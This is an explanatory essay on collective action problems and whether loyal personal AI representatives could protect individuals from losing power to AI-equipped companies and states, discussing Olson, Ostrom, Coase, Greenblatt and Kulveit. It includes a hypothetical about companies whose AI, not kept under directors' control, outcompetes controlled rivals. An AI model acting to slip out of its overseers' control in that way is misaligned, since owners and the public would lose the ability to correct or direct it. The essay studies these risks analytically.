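# How AI could make collective action harder for individuals

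## What a collective action problem is

A collective action problem arises when a group would gain by acting together but doesn't, because of the choices its members make individually. For example, neighbours who all want a cleaner street may leave the sweeping to one another, and fishing crews may empty a lake this year even though they all want it full next year. Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) credits David Hume with the first explicit and general statement of the problem, in 1739–40. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he drops out. But a thousand people, he argued, can hardly agree on a plan at all, and each will look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

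AI affects collective action because it changes what people can do alone and what organisations can do to them. Whether it would help to give everyone an AI representative (an AI system that advises, bargains and acts for one person and is loyal to that person) depends on why groups fail to act together. People often confuse two causes: members may not want to contribute, or they may be willing but not know whether others will. Cullity reserves the term "collective action problem" for conflicts of interest and calls failures of information "coordination problems". A wider sense that covers both is more useful in practice, since the group misses out on the benefit either way, though the two causes need very different remedies.

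### Not wanting to contribute

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, including those who did not help provide it. Street lighting and clean air are common examples. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) pointed out that whenever a group achieves a common goal, it has provided a public good to its own members. A higher wage for a whole trade is a public good for the workers in it, and a tariff is one for the producers it protects. Free riding means enjoying a public good without helping to provide it.

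A building has 100 tenants, and each can pay $100 into a common cause, such as a legal fund against the landlord. Every $100 paid in brings the tenants $300, which they share equally. A tenant who pays therefore gets back $3 from her own payment and is $97 worse off. If *k* other tenants pay, she ends up with 3(*k* + 1) − 100 dollars by paying and 3*k* dollars by not paying, so she is $97 better off not paying, however many others pay.

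| Other tenants who pay | Her result if she pays | Her result if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$97 | $0 |
| 33 | $2 | $99 |
| 66 | $101 | $198 |
| 99 | $200 | $297 |

If all 100 pay, each gains $200. If each follows her own interest, nobody pays and nobody gains. Game theorists call this a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person does better by refusing, whatever the others do, yet everyone prefers the outcome where all pay to the one where nobody does.

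The problem in this example remains even when everyone understands the situation. A tenant who knows exactly what the other 99 will do still does better by keeping her money. An AI loyal to her would correctly advise her not to pay, and a smarter AI would give the same advice.

By Olson's reasoning, a tenant who stops paying need not worry that others will quit too and the fund will collapse. In a large group, one missing payer makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody changes plans because of her. He compared her to a firm in a competitive market. All the firms would like a higher price, but a firm that cuts its own output to get one merely sells less at the old price. He also observed that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and the usefulness of law and order.

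Real tenants care about more than the $97. According to Cullity, people want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them, which favours paying, but they also dislike being a "sucker" who carries other people, which favours refusing. These motives can therefore prevent a collective action problem that perfectly selfish people would have, or create one that selfish people would avoid. Experiments suggest that the wish for other people's good opinion has less influence as groups grow.

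### Not knowing whether others will

In an assurance problem, each person wants to act if enough others do, but is harmed by acting with too few. Suppose the same tenants consider a rent strike, which works only if at least 60 of the 100 join. Each striker gains $200 if it succeeds and loses $500 if it fails. Those who stay out get nothing either way.

Free riding is impossible here, because the gain goes only to people who strike. A tenant holds back because she doubts the others will join. Let *p* be the chance that the strike succeeds if she joins. Her expected gain is 200*p* − 500(1 − *p*), so she should join only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Even a tenant who badly wants the strike should not join if she puts its chances at 60%, because joining would cost her $80 on average.

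Small shifts in what people expect of each other can determine whether they join. Suppose she thinks each of her 99 neighbours has an independent 65% chance of joining. The strike would then succeed about nine times in ten, and joining would be an easy decision. If the chance is 55%, the strike would succeed only about one time in five, and no careful person would join.

There are two stable outcomes: everyone strikes, or nobody does. All the tenants prefer the strike, but if nobody expects it, nobody has a reason to strike alone. The political scientist Jon Hovi (1986) described an extreme case in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*. Each neighbour values a quiet Sunday morning more than a trimmed lawn, but a single mower ruins the quiet for all. If one neighbour wrongly suspects another of preferring the lawn, the arrangement can break down. The tenants' strike can still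 work if 40 of them don't join, but in a larger group each member must guess the intentions of more people.

Knowing the facts may not be enough for people to act together. Say that 80 tenants are willing to strike, and an organiser pushes a note with that number under every door. Each tenant now knows the number, but she may still wonder whether her neighbours read the note, whether they believed it, and whether they think that she did. A willing tenant who doubts what the others know has a reason to stay at home, and a neighbour who foresees her doubt has a reason too. Common knowledge, in which everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on, would settle the matter. Hume's two neighbours had it without effort. Among 80 tenants, a meeting in the courtyard at which they all raise their hands in full view of each other comes close to creating it.

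Information about what others will do can start a strike among willing tenants, but it can't by itself fill the legal fund. If a tenant learns that all 99 others will certainly strike, she gains $200 by joining them. But learning that all 99 others have paid into the fund gives her no new reason to pay, because she ends up with $297 if she keeps her money and $200 if she pays.

Many real campaigns mix the two problems. If a successful strike instead lowered the rent for the whole building, including tenants who didn't join, a tenant's choice would affect the rent only if exactly 59 others went on strike. She would then be pivotal, meaning that her choice decides whether the group succeeds. If fewer others joined, she would take the risk for nothing, and if more did, she would get the lower rent whether or not she took part. Hovi found the same structure in a committee vote that needs a minimum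 turnout, and he argued that goods provided all at once when contributions reach a threshold are often easier to obtain than goods that grow a little with every contribution. The chance of being pivotal gives at least some members a selfish reason to help, but nobody has that chance with the legal fund.

### What it costs to agree

Even tenants who are willing to act and trust each other have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. The costs of doing this are called transaction costs. Olson included the costs of communicating, bargaining, and setting up and staffing an organisation. He noted that a group must meet some minimum of these costs before it gets any benefit, and that this minimum grows with the number of members.

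A contract for the legal fund that takes effect only if all 100 tenants sign would make every tenant pivotal. Each would get $200 if she signed along with the rest and nothing if she refused, so she would have no reason to free ride. But Olson saw that unanimity gives every member the power of a hold-out, someone whose consent the others need and who refuses it to get better terms. The other 99 tenants stand to gain $19,800 between them, and one tenant can ask for a large part of that. If several try it, the deal may well collapse.

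### Why small groups have the advantage

Olson is best known for arguing that large groups serve their common interests worse than small ones. He gave three reasons, and the legal fund illustrates them well enough.

One is that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If the building had only two tenants, a tenant who paid $100 would get back $150, and she would pay without help or persuasion. With three tenants she would break even. With ten she would get back $30, and with a hundred, $3. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) gives the example of a group of a million, where each member receives a millionth of what her effort produces.

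Olson's next reason is that in a large group, it is less likely that any member or handful of members stands to gain enough to pay for everyone. A group that does have such a member is much more likely to succeed. Suppose a shop on the ground floor receives 40% of whatever the fund wins. It gets back $120 for every $100 it puts in, so it will pay whether or not anyone else does, while the people upstairs get the rest for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and he thought it could help to explain why large countries pay more than their share of the costs of alliances such as NATO.

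The remaining reason is the cost of organising, which rises with the size of the group. For these three reasons, small groups with large individual stakes have an advantage over large groups with small stakes, even when the large group has more to lose in total. A few producers can organise to lobby for a tariff, while the consumers who pay for it mostly don't organise against it. Olson observed that most taxpayers and the unemployed also belong to no organisation that works for them.

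Some large groups do organise. Olson attributed this to "selective incentives", which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. A union may make membership a condition of employment, and a professional association may offer its members insurance or referrals. People who are already well placed can obtain such incentives more easily. Physicians and lawyers usually organised before manual workers did, and the unemployed have no workplace to picket.

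Olson's claim about size describes a strong tendency rather than a law. Hovi reports an objection by the political scientist John Chamberlin, who showed that the shrinking share applies only to goods that people divide between them. If each $100 bought better lighting in the hall, worth $3 to every tenant however many lived there, the payer would lose $97 whether the building had 40 tenants or 400, so size would not weaken her incentive. Size can still do harm in other ways. When someone is drowning and one rescuer is enough, each extra bystander makes it easier to believe that somebody else will jump in. Hovi cites a proof that, when every bystander leaves the choice partly to chance, the probability that anyone attempts a rescue falls as the crowd grows. The costs of organising also rise with numbers, whether or not the good is one that people divide.

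### Groups that govern themselves

Many readers concluded from arguments of this kind that people who share a pasture or a fishery will ruin it unless a government takes charge or someone owns it privately. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades checking whether they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is a centrepiece of the research on how groups solve such problems without government control or private ownership.

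Ostrom and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find ones they could compare. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out their own informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Later work in Nepal, which grew to cover 229 irrigation systems, found that farmer-run systems generally did better than government-run ones on canal condition, water supply to the farthest fields and harvest size.

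Ostrom looked for the specific rules that made some arrangements last, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The lasting arrangements shared more general features. It was clear who could use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who lived under them could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Users had an easy way to settle disputes, and the government let them make their own rules.

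In laboratory experiments, her team varied one condition at a time while groups of eight people drew on a shared resource for money. Groups that could not communicate overused it, even more than the theory of selfish players predicts. When people could talk face to face, they promised to hold back and mostly kept their word, although nobody could enforce the promise. The groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the highest possible return after deducting the fines. In a related experiment in Colombian villages, an outside rule backed by rare inspections worked less well than letting people talk.

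This evidence refutes the claim that people who share a resource must always ruin it, but it weakens Olson's argument only in part. The successful groups were mostly small or moderate in size, and their members could usually watch one another. The fines they imposed are what Olson called selective incentives. Where people could not talk and did not know each other's reputations, they behaved roughly as the pessimists expected. Ostrom warned that many groups try to organise and fail.

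### A person's power and a group's power

Early in his book, Olson distinguished purely personal aims from shared ones. People can usually pursue personal aims best by acting alone; nobody, as he put it, needs an organisation to play solitaire. But if they pursue a shared aim separately, they will either not achieve it or not achieve enough of it.

A tenant's power to pursue her own aims includes her skill in negotiating her lease, spotting an error in a bill or finding a cheaper flat. The tenants' power to pursue their shared aims depends on their leverage and their ability to use it together. Leverage is the loss a group can impose by withholding its work, money, votes or obedience. Withholding rent is a nuisance to the landlord if one tenant does it and a serious problem if 60 do. If the landlord is a property company, it is an institution, meaning an organisation that can act as one party.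 It can settle on a single response to the strike, while 60 tenants must each decide to take part. Good advice could get each of the 100 tenants a better lease and still leave the legal fund empty, because a tenant who paid in $100 would still get only $3 back.

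## The argument that a personal AI for everyone is not enough

In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (May 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed three measures against the danger that most people lose their influence once nobody needs their labour. One was to give every person an AI representative while people still have power to protect.

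The representative would have to be aligned, meaning it really tries to do what its user wants, and competitive, meaning it is about as capable as the AI working for everyone else. It would advise her, act for her, and tell her when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards. Greenblatt argued that most of the danger would disappear if everyone had one early enough.

Greenblatt's reasoning is partly about money. Someone who owns a millionth of the world's wealth will still own a millionth in thirty years if she earns the same return as other investors and reinvests as much as they do, whether or not anyone wants to employ her. Without help she might invest badly and fall behind, but with a good representative she could copy the strategies of the most successful investors, which he calls strategy stealing. The rest of his reasoning is about noticing threats in time. Personal AIs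 could warn shareholders that managers no longer answered to them, and voters that elections were about to stop mattering, so that they could act while their shares and votes still counted.

Greenblatt also wanted regulation, or at least a norm, that would make AI companies open their models to deep customisation, so that other firms could compete to turn them into loyal representatives for individual users. A separate layer of restrictions would block uses such as making biological weapons. He also wanted companies to release new models more often, so that people's representatives would not lag far behind the systems the companies use internally. He was unsure whether good representatives would arrive before much of the damage had happened.

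### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the danger that Greenblatt had in mind. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI suddenly seizing power. These systems serve people fairly well today, partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens has to give some weight to what they want, even between elections.

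If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Managers who keep people in jobs that AI does better lose business to those who don't, so managers are under pressure to hand over more work, and each step may look sensible at the time. When people lose power in one area, they can then lose it in another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence politics. The paper argues that the process could become impossible to reverse. Most people could still end up with little say even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Greenblatt doubts that all humans would lose power in this way, but finds it quite plausible that power would end up with a smaller group.

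### Kulveit's reply

Kulveit and his co-authors had themselves recommended developing AI delegates to speak for people, so he was not against the idea. But in June 2025 Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argued that such delegates would not be enough. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies and states will have AI representatives too.
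2. Their AI will be stronger than an ordinary person's, or they will have more of it.
3. AI suits the way an organisation thinks better than human brains did, so organisations gain more from the change than individuals do.
4. An institution's AIs share its goals and information, whereas the AIs of individuals serve different people with different goals.
5. Individuals' relative power may therefore fall, even while their own tools improve.

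Kulveit asks readers to imagine that people hold about 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. The split is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose AI doubles what every person can do and quadruples what every institution can do. On Kulveit's scale, people go from 60 to 120, while corporations and states together go from 40 to 160. People can do more than before, but their share of the total has dropped from 60% to about 43%. If AI had doubled the abilities of people and institutions alike, people's share would have stayed at 60%.

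A smaller share is not necessarily harmful. In a comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which announced the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and that people don't generally think this was bad. Whether a loss of relative power hurts depends on what the stronger party can now do. A landlord doesn't harm his tenants just by growing richer than they are, but if he grows rich enough to sit out any rent strike, he can raise the rent as he likes.

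Kulveit conceded that AI representatives would help at the margin. He would rather have them than live in a world where only corporations and states are well represented.

### Will institutions have better AI?

Institutions will almost certainly have AI of their own. Kulveit says that anyone who expects otherwise has to explain how individuals would get loyal AI while the AI companies and the US government would not. One commenter on *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* agreed, and proposed that a government assign every citizen an AI of equal power, which citizens could adjust to their own values. The AIs would then debate under fixed rules in a kind of parliament. The commenter thought this would work only if private AI were also banned from competing outside the parliament, because otherwise the wealthy would buy smarter AI and reckless people would get ahead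 by supervising theirs less.

Such a chamber would remove differences in strength between citizens' AIs, but it needs a government that sets it up fairly and then leaves it alone. A critic in the comments on Greenblatt's post expected the opposite. A government could require every representative to put the law before its user's instructions, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Kulveit's remedy raises the same worry, since he concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. Citizens would have to create such a state and keep watch over it. Both are public goods, so each citizen has a reason to leave the work to others.

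Kulveit expects institutions to have stronger AI than individuals, and he uses a lawsuit as an example. Someone who sues a large company today probably faces better lawyers than her own, but they are human, and she or her lawyer may outsmart them. With AI, the company can buy better thinking by paying for a better model and more computation. If she has a cheap model and the company runs the best one with maximum computation, Kulveit expects her to lose.

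He admits that this is not clear, and he would like a theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains two sides can reach. His research group, ACS, tried to study this by having AIs negotiate with each other, but it had to cut nearly all of the work for lack of funding. The effect probably varies a lot from case to case. A tenant with a valid receipt can prove she paid her rent, however clever the landlord's AI is. She is at more risk when the result depends on persuasion, or on who finds an obscure clause in a 90-page lease.

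The critic in Greenblatt's comments also argued that personal AI would come too late to help most people. While AI is weak enough that results depend on the user's skill, the staff of large companies and governments have the advantage because they work on such matters full time. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, most people will already have lost their power. This argument assumes there will be no period in between when AI representatives are good enough to help an unskilled user and people still have votes and savings. Greenblatt's proposal depends on such a period, and he didn't estimate how long it might last.

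Another commenter objected to treating "the powers that be" as a single group. Governments, parties and companies are rivals, and even politicians in office have to win support from groups inside and outside their own party. If several of these groups have powerful AI, some will push for changes that others resist. The commenter thought this might make society more stable and less corrupt.

Rivalry between companies or parties gives individuals an opportunity, but it won't protect them on every issue. Two property companies may compete for tenants and still lobby together against rent control, because both would gain from defeating it. A company or party also needs a reason to side with individuals, such as wanting their votes, custom or labour, and this reason is weaker if people no longer have much to withhold.

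Even if everyone had equally good AI, that would not guarantee equal results. A commenter on Kulveit's post cited *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, by the economist Thomas Piketty, for the point that large fortunes are easier to increase than small ones. Suppose a small saver earns 5% a year and a large fund earns 7%, because some investments are open only to people with a lot of money. After thirty years the saver has more than four times what she started with, but her savings have shrunk by about 43% relative to the fund's. Her AI representative may know exactly what the fund is doing and still be unable to copy it, because strategy stealing works only if the best strategies are open to people with small sums.

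### Does AI suit organisations better than people?

A human brain is good at running one person. A corporation has to spread its thinking over many brains, so it loses information, has trouble coordinating and is slowed by bottlenecks in decision-making. Kulveit argues that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you", because handing the thinking to AI would rid the corporation of many of these problems, while a single person never had most of them.

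This is plausible for work that consists of gathering and combining information. But a company's staff also have conflicting interests. The head of a failing division may hide bad news to protect her budget, and an AI loyal to her would help her hide it. To get the full benefit of AI, a company has to make it loyal to the company as a whole, and people who gain from the old arrangement may resist. Kulveit's premise is therefore more plausible for new organisations built around AI than for old ones that add it to an existing hierarchy.

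Another commenter on Kulveit's post asked why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their shareholders. Owners can replace a board that works against them, and voters can do much the same to a government. If owners and voters all had honest AI advisers, managers and ministers would find it hard to hide things from them. An institution made stronger by AI would then serve its owners or voters more effectively.

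This is a good reply to the claim that everyone will lose power, but it is less reassuring for the average person. Many people own few shares or none, so most people could have little influence even if owners stay in charge. Greenblatt's view allows for this, since he expects that power might end up with a smaller group.

Competition could also put people who stay in control of their AI at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies compete until only one survives. The directors of one tell their AI to make the company as strong as possible. The directors of the other give the same instruction but add that they must remain in charge. If that condition slows the second company at all, the first may win, even though its directors no longer control it. A defender of Greenblatt's view can answer that a loyal AI could compete just as hard as any other and still let its directors decide what to do with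 the gains. The disagreement is over whether human control sets a company back slightly, and only once, or keeps setting it back for as long as it competes.

Shareholders and voters who know about a problem still have to act on it together. A shareholder with a millionth of a company's shares has little reason to pay for a campaign against the board. Greenblatt's proposal works best when the action itself takes little effort, as voting does. Many people vote without studying the issues because studying takes time, and an AI representative could do it for them. The proposal would help much less with actions that require a large sacrifice however well informed people are, such as going on strike.

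### Do many loyal AIs add up to a group?

Kulveit thinks individuals would have trouble even if institutions had more AI than they did but not better AI. A corporation could design its AIs to work together and share all their information. Individuals' AIs would each follow a different person's goals and might have difficulty coordinating.

One commenter replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be the only ones to benefit. This reply depends on shared values, whereas Kulveit's premise is that individuals' goals differ. But people with different goals often share some interests. The 100 tenants may disagree about religion, politics and noise but all want lower rent.

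The tenants' representatives could be very useful for the rent strike. They could ask one another overnight who is willing to join and report back in the morning, provided that each could trust the others' answers. They would be less useful for the legal fund, because even if all the tenants agreed on the goal, a representative loyal to one tenant alone would still advise her not to pay.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that "aligned" could mean loyal only to the user, or it could include some concern for other people. The commenter predicted that under the first meaning, the proposal would lead to vast coordination problems and soon to war, unless society also had a way of reaching consensus that worked at least as well as today's. The commenter added that 2–4% of humans are sociopaths, whose representatives would be correspondingly less considerate. War is a strong prediction,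 and the comment doesn't explain how it would come about, but the commenter is right that "aligned" is ambiguous. A representative that cared about the neighbours might advise a tenant to pay into the fund, but it would then be giving up some of her money for their sake. Many people would want that because they care about their neighbours too, while others would look for a different representative.

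Greenblatt seems to assume that coordination will come fairly easily. He writes that AI advisers could study how to keep society's institutions in line with people's interests, and could pool research funding from many people as needed. Such research would be a public good, so funding it would raise a free-rider problem, as the legal fund does. He also says that AI-assisted contracts and coordination would be good to have, but that making progress on them now would be tricky.

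*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic for a related reason. It argues that because the process is gradual, people will understand it much better once it has begun, and they can use powerful AI to respond. It adds that in the most extreme case, where everyone loses power, every human will have an extremely large incentive to stop it. By Olson's reasoning, though, a large shared stake does not give each person a good reason to contribute. A few people with very large individual stakes might pay for a solution themselves, as the shop on the ground floor did, but they would probably choose one that suits them.

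David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, has put the sceptical claim more cautiously. He wrote that even fully aligned representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor", though he said he was not certain of this. For him, the key empirical question is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

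He gave the example of several local governments in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats' intelligence might help them negotiate an end to it, but it also gives them more ways to wreck a deal. Each might try to be the first to make a demand that it cannot take back, so that the others have to give in. If two of them do this at the same time with incompatible demands, there is no deal. The less capable diplomats might also turn down a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear that it contains something that will ruin them later.

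Duvenaud also compared people in the future to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human advocates who honestly work for them. The advocates can see what is happening, but they can't always make money as freely as independent humans, so over time they become a small and weak constituency. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even the monkeys who own index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. This outcome depends on the rent rising faster than the monkeys' investments. Honest advocates only slow the monkeys' decline unless strategy stealing works, in which case the monkeys own part of the growing city and can keep up with the rent.

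*Human empowerment in an AI society*, a later essay that builds on the paper, also allows for both outcomes. AI could defeat the methods people use to check that others are keeping an agreement, and many agreements would fail without those checks. It could also provide better methods, such as monitoring that detects violations without exposing private information. If checking improves faster than cheating, people will be able to make agreements that they could not safely make before.

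### What evidence could settle

Several of Kulveit's premises are empirical. Few people doubt that institutions will have their own AI, though this remains to be seen. Researchers could measure how far the AI that ordinary people use lags behind the best AI on the market. Experiments with AI agents could test how much that gap matters in a negotiation, and whether AIs with the same owner coordinate better than AIs with different owners. Researchers would have to compare organisations and individuals over several years to find out whether organisations gain more from AI.

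Other parts of the argument are conceptual. AI representatives serve different people by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. The payoffs alone imply that a tenant does better by keeping her $100. People also have to decide what loyalty should mean and whether a smaller share of power is bad in itself. It is also partly a matter of definition whether a company's growing power counts as human power if its owners still control it.

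The conclusion about relative power is an empirical claim, but testing it requires a measure of power. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report (Moon and Boudreaux, April 2026), proposes one based on decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members are decisive. If AI systems take two of the seats, a decisive coalition may include only one human. If they take three, they can decide without any humans.

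Moon and Boudreaux want governments and companies to track the size and make-up of such groups over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. They distinguish three ways people can lose influence: fewer humans take part in decisions, AI systems gain a say in them, or AI systems influence which options reach the humans who decide. In the worst case in their model, a single minimal group decides everything.

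Applying the measure to personal AI would require deciding how to count people whose AI acts for them. If a million citizens let their AI representatives vote for them, observers could count either a million humans in the decisive group or none. The answer depends on whether the citizens could still overrule their representatives, and on whether the AI had already decided which options the citizens would see.

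## If AI makes bargaining almost free, does free riding end?

An AI representative would advise a tenant not to pay $100 into the legal fund, because she would get back only $3. An optimist can reply that if AI makes contracts almost free to negotiate and enforce, all 100 tenants could agree to pay on condition that the others do. This hope goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain their way out of many conflicts if bargaining costs nothing.

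### The Coase theorem

Suppose smoke from a bakery does $100 of damage a week to the washing at the laundry next door, and a filter costs $60 a week. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the bakery will buy the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the bakery has a right to make smoke, the laundry can offer it $80 a week to fit the filter, and each ends up $20 a week better off. The bakery fits the filter in both cases. If the filter cost $150 a week, the smoke would continue in both cases, because the damage would cost less than the filter.

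Coase made the argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), and the economist George Stigler later named it the "Coase theorem". Bar-Gill and Engel (2015), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, list four conditions for it: property rights are perfect, contracts are enforceable, people's preferences are common knowledge, and transaction costs are zero. Under these conditions, who holds the right at the start affects who ends up richer, but the outcome is always efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

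Economists still disagree about what the Coase theorem means. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, describes it as one of the most influential and controversial economic ideas since the Second World War. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, note that people rarely state it formally and that nobody has proved it in full generality. They add that Coase's own examples involved two parties, one of which harmed the other, so free riding did not arise.

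### Krier's case for cheap bargaining

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, argues that AI could remove most of the transaction costs that stop such deals today. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his view, disputes over leaf blowers, parks and factory smoke end in blunt bans and political fights because the people involved can't easily find each other, state exact terms and make a deal binding. A personal AI agent would know its user's preferences in detail and could negotiate with millions of other agents in a split second.

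In one of his examples, a delivery truck's route would take it down a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel fumes. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and either pays or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to the hospital, the agents drop the price for her.

Krier expects the same technology to help large groups against powerful opponents. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and set a single, non-negotiable price for accepting the increase. He says this would solve the residents' collective action problem.

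Krier also addresses hold-outs. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby. The homeowners could form a voluntary bargaining club, in which each privately enters the lowest sum she would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same price if the deal goes through. Krier argues that an owner who inflates her number therefore doesn't raise her own payment and only risks killing the deal. People who repeatedly inflate their claims would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they claim. A coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. Courts would enforce the contracts, so a trucking company couldn't agree to a fee and then refuse to pay.

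Krier also accepts that bargaining has limits. It needs an agreed starting point, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and he leaves that choice to existing law and democratic politics. A poor farmer may sell a pollution right cheaply because he needs cash now, and Krier suggests that governments or philanthropists provide basic agents for people who can't afford them. Rulers can't credibly promise not to exploit their power later, since nobody outside the state can enforce a contract with it. The state also has to stop people who don't want a deal, such as a terrorist with a pathogen.

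Krier thinks the bargaining works whichever side society gives the rights to, and that the choice matters because it affects who ends up richer. That fairly describes the bakery and the laundry, but with 10,000 residents the choice also determines what can go wrong. If the factory has the right to emit, the residents have to raise money to stop it, and anyone who stays out of the coalition breathes the same clean air for free. If the residents have the right to clean air, the factory has to buy their consent, and each resident can overstate her price. Economists have studied both problems, and easier communication alone doesn't solve either, even if AI-written messages don't clog the negotiations.

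### Choosing whether to take part

Late in his career, Olson returned to free riding with the economist Avinash Dixit. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997, published in a journal in 2000), they argue that an agreement is voluntary only if people are free to stay out of the negotiation. They therefore split the process into two stages. Each person first decides alone whether to take part, and those who do then bargain as Coase imagined, with costless enforcement.

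Suppose three neighbours share a dark lane. A lamp costs $15 and would be worth $10 to each of them, so none of them would buy it alone. If two split the cost, each pays $7.50 for a net gain of $2.50, and if all three split it, each pays $5 and gains $5. But a neighbour who stays out while the other two buy the lamp gets the same $10 benefit without paying.

Let *p* be the chance that each neighbour joins. If a neighbour joins, she gains $2.50 when exactly one of the others joins and $5 when both do, so on average she gains

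2.5 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 5*p*² = 5*p*.

If she stays out, she gains $10 when both of the others join and otherwise nothing, so on average she gains 10*p*². She is willing to leave her choice to chance only if the two averages are equal:

5*p* = 10*p*², so *p* = 1/2.

The neighbours get the lamp if at least two of them join, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 1/2. So half the time they go without it, even though it is worth $30 to them and costs $15, talking is free, and they all know one another's values.

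Now suppose there are six neighbours and the lamp costs $30, which is still $5 a head. Three joiners would only break even, so it takes four. A joiner gains $2.50 if three others join, $4 if four do and $5 if all five do. Someone who stays out gains $10 if at least four others join. The two averages are equal when

25*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 5*p*⁵ = 50*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*⁵.

For any *p* above zero, this simplifies to 10*p*² − 16*p* + 5 = 0, which gives *p* ≈ 0.43. The chance that at least four of the six join is 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶, or about 22%. With twelve neighbours, the lamp almost never gets built.

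| Neighbours | Cost of the lamp | Joiners needed | Chance that each joins | Chance of getting the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | $30 | 4 | 43% | 22% |
| 12 | $60 | 7 | 19% | 0.3% |

These numbers describe a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone joins with the same probability and nobody can do better by changing her plan alone. The game has other equilibria. If two of the three neighbours expect each other to join and the third to stay out, each of the two would lose $2.50 by leaving and the third would lose $5 by joining, so all three are certain to get the lamp. In another equilibrium, nobody joins, because a lone joiner can't buy anything. In yet another, one neighbour always joins and each of the other two joins a third of the time. All three joining is not an equilibrium, since any one of them could leave and get $10 instead of $5.

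Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. In *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, Wakayama and Yamato (2019) focus on the symmetric equilibrium, partly because people would find it hard to coordinate on any other. That focus is reasonable for strangers who decide separately, but AI representatives could talk to each other before deciding.

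For example, the three representatives could draw two names at random. Each neighbour whose name is drawn gains $2.50 by joining and nothing by refusing, so she joins, and the third gets her light for free. Before the draw, each neighbour's expected gain is $5, the same as if all three had shared the cost. Krier has something like this in mind when he writes that agents could condition their actions on shared signals. It is probably the best answer to Dixit and Olson that easy communication makes possible.

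But a neighbour can refuse to take part in the draw. If she sets her representative to ignore every message about the lamp, the other two still gain by buying it, and she gets $10 for certain instead of $5 on average. If two neighbours do this, nobody buys the lamp. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider it uncontroversial that people can commit to ignoring offers for as long as they like. An AI representative might make that easier, because software doesn't feel awkward about ignoring the neighbours.

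The draw also works badly in large groups. Suppose a cleaner river is worth $10 to each of 10,000 residents and costs $50,000. Five thousand residents would only break even, so it takes 5,001, who would gain $10 in total, or a fifth of a cent each. If joining costs even one cent, the residents whose names come up will refuse. Krier expects AI to cut a $10,000 legal bill to pennies, but that would still be too expensive in this example. Dixit and Olson found that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model.

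The result changes if participants can commit in advance to buy nothing unless everyone joins, as with pledges that take effect only if enough others sign. Without such a commitment, the other 4,999 residents know that the 5,001 would go ahead for their fifth of a cent, so they can stay out and still benefit.

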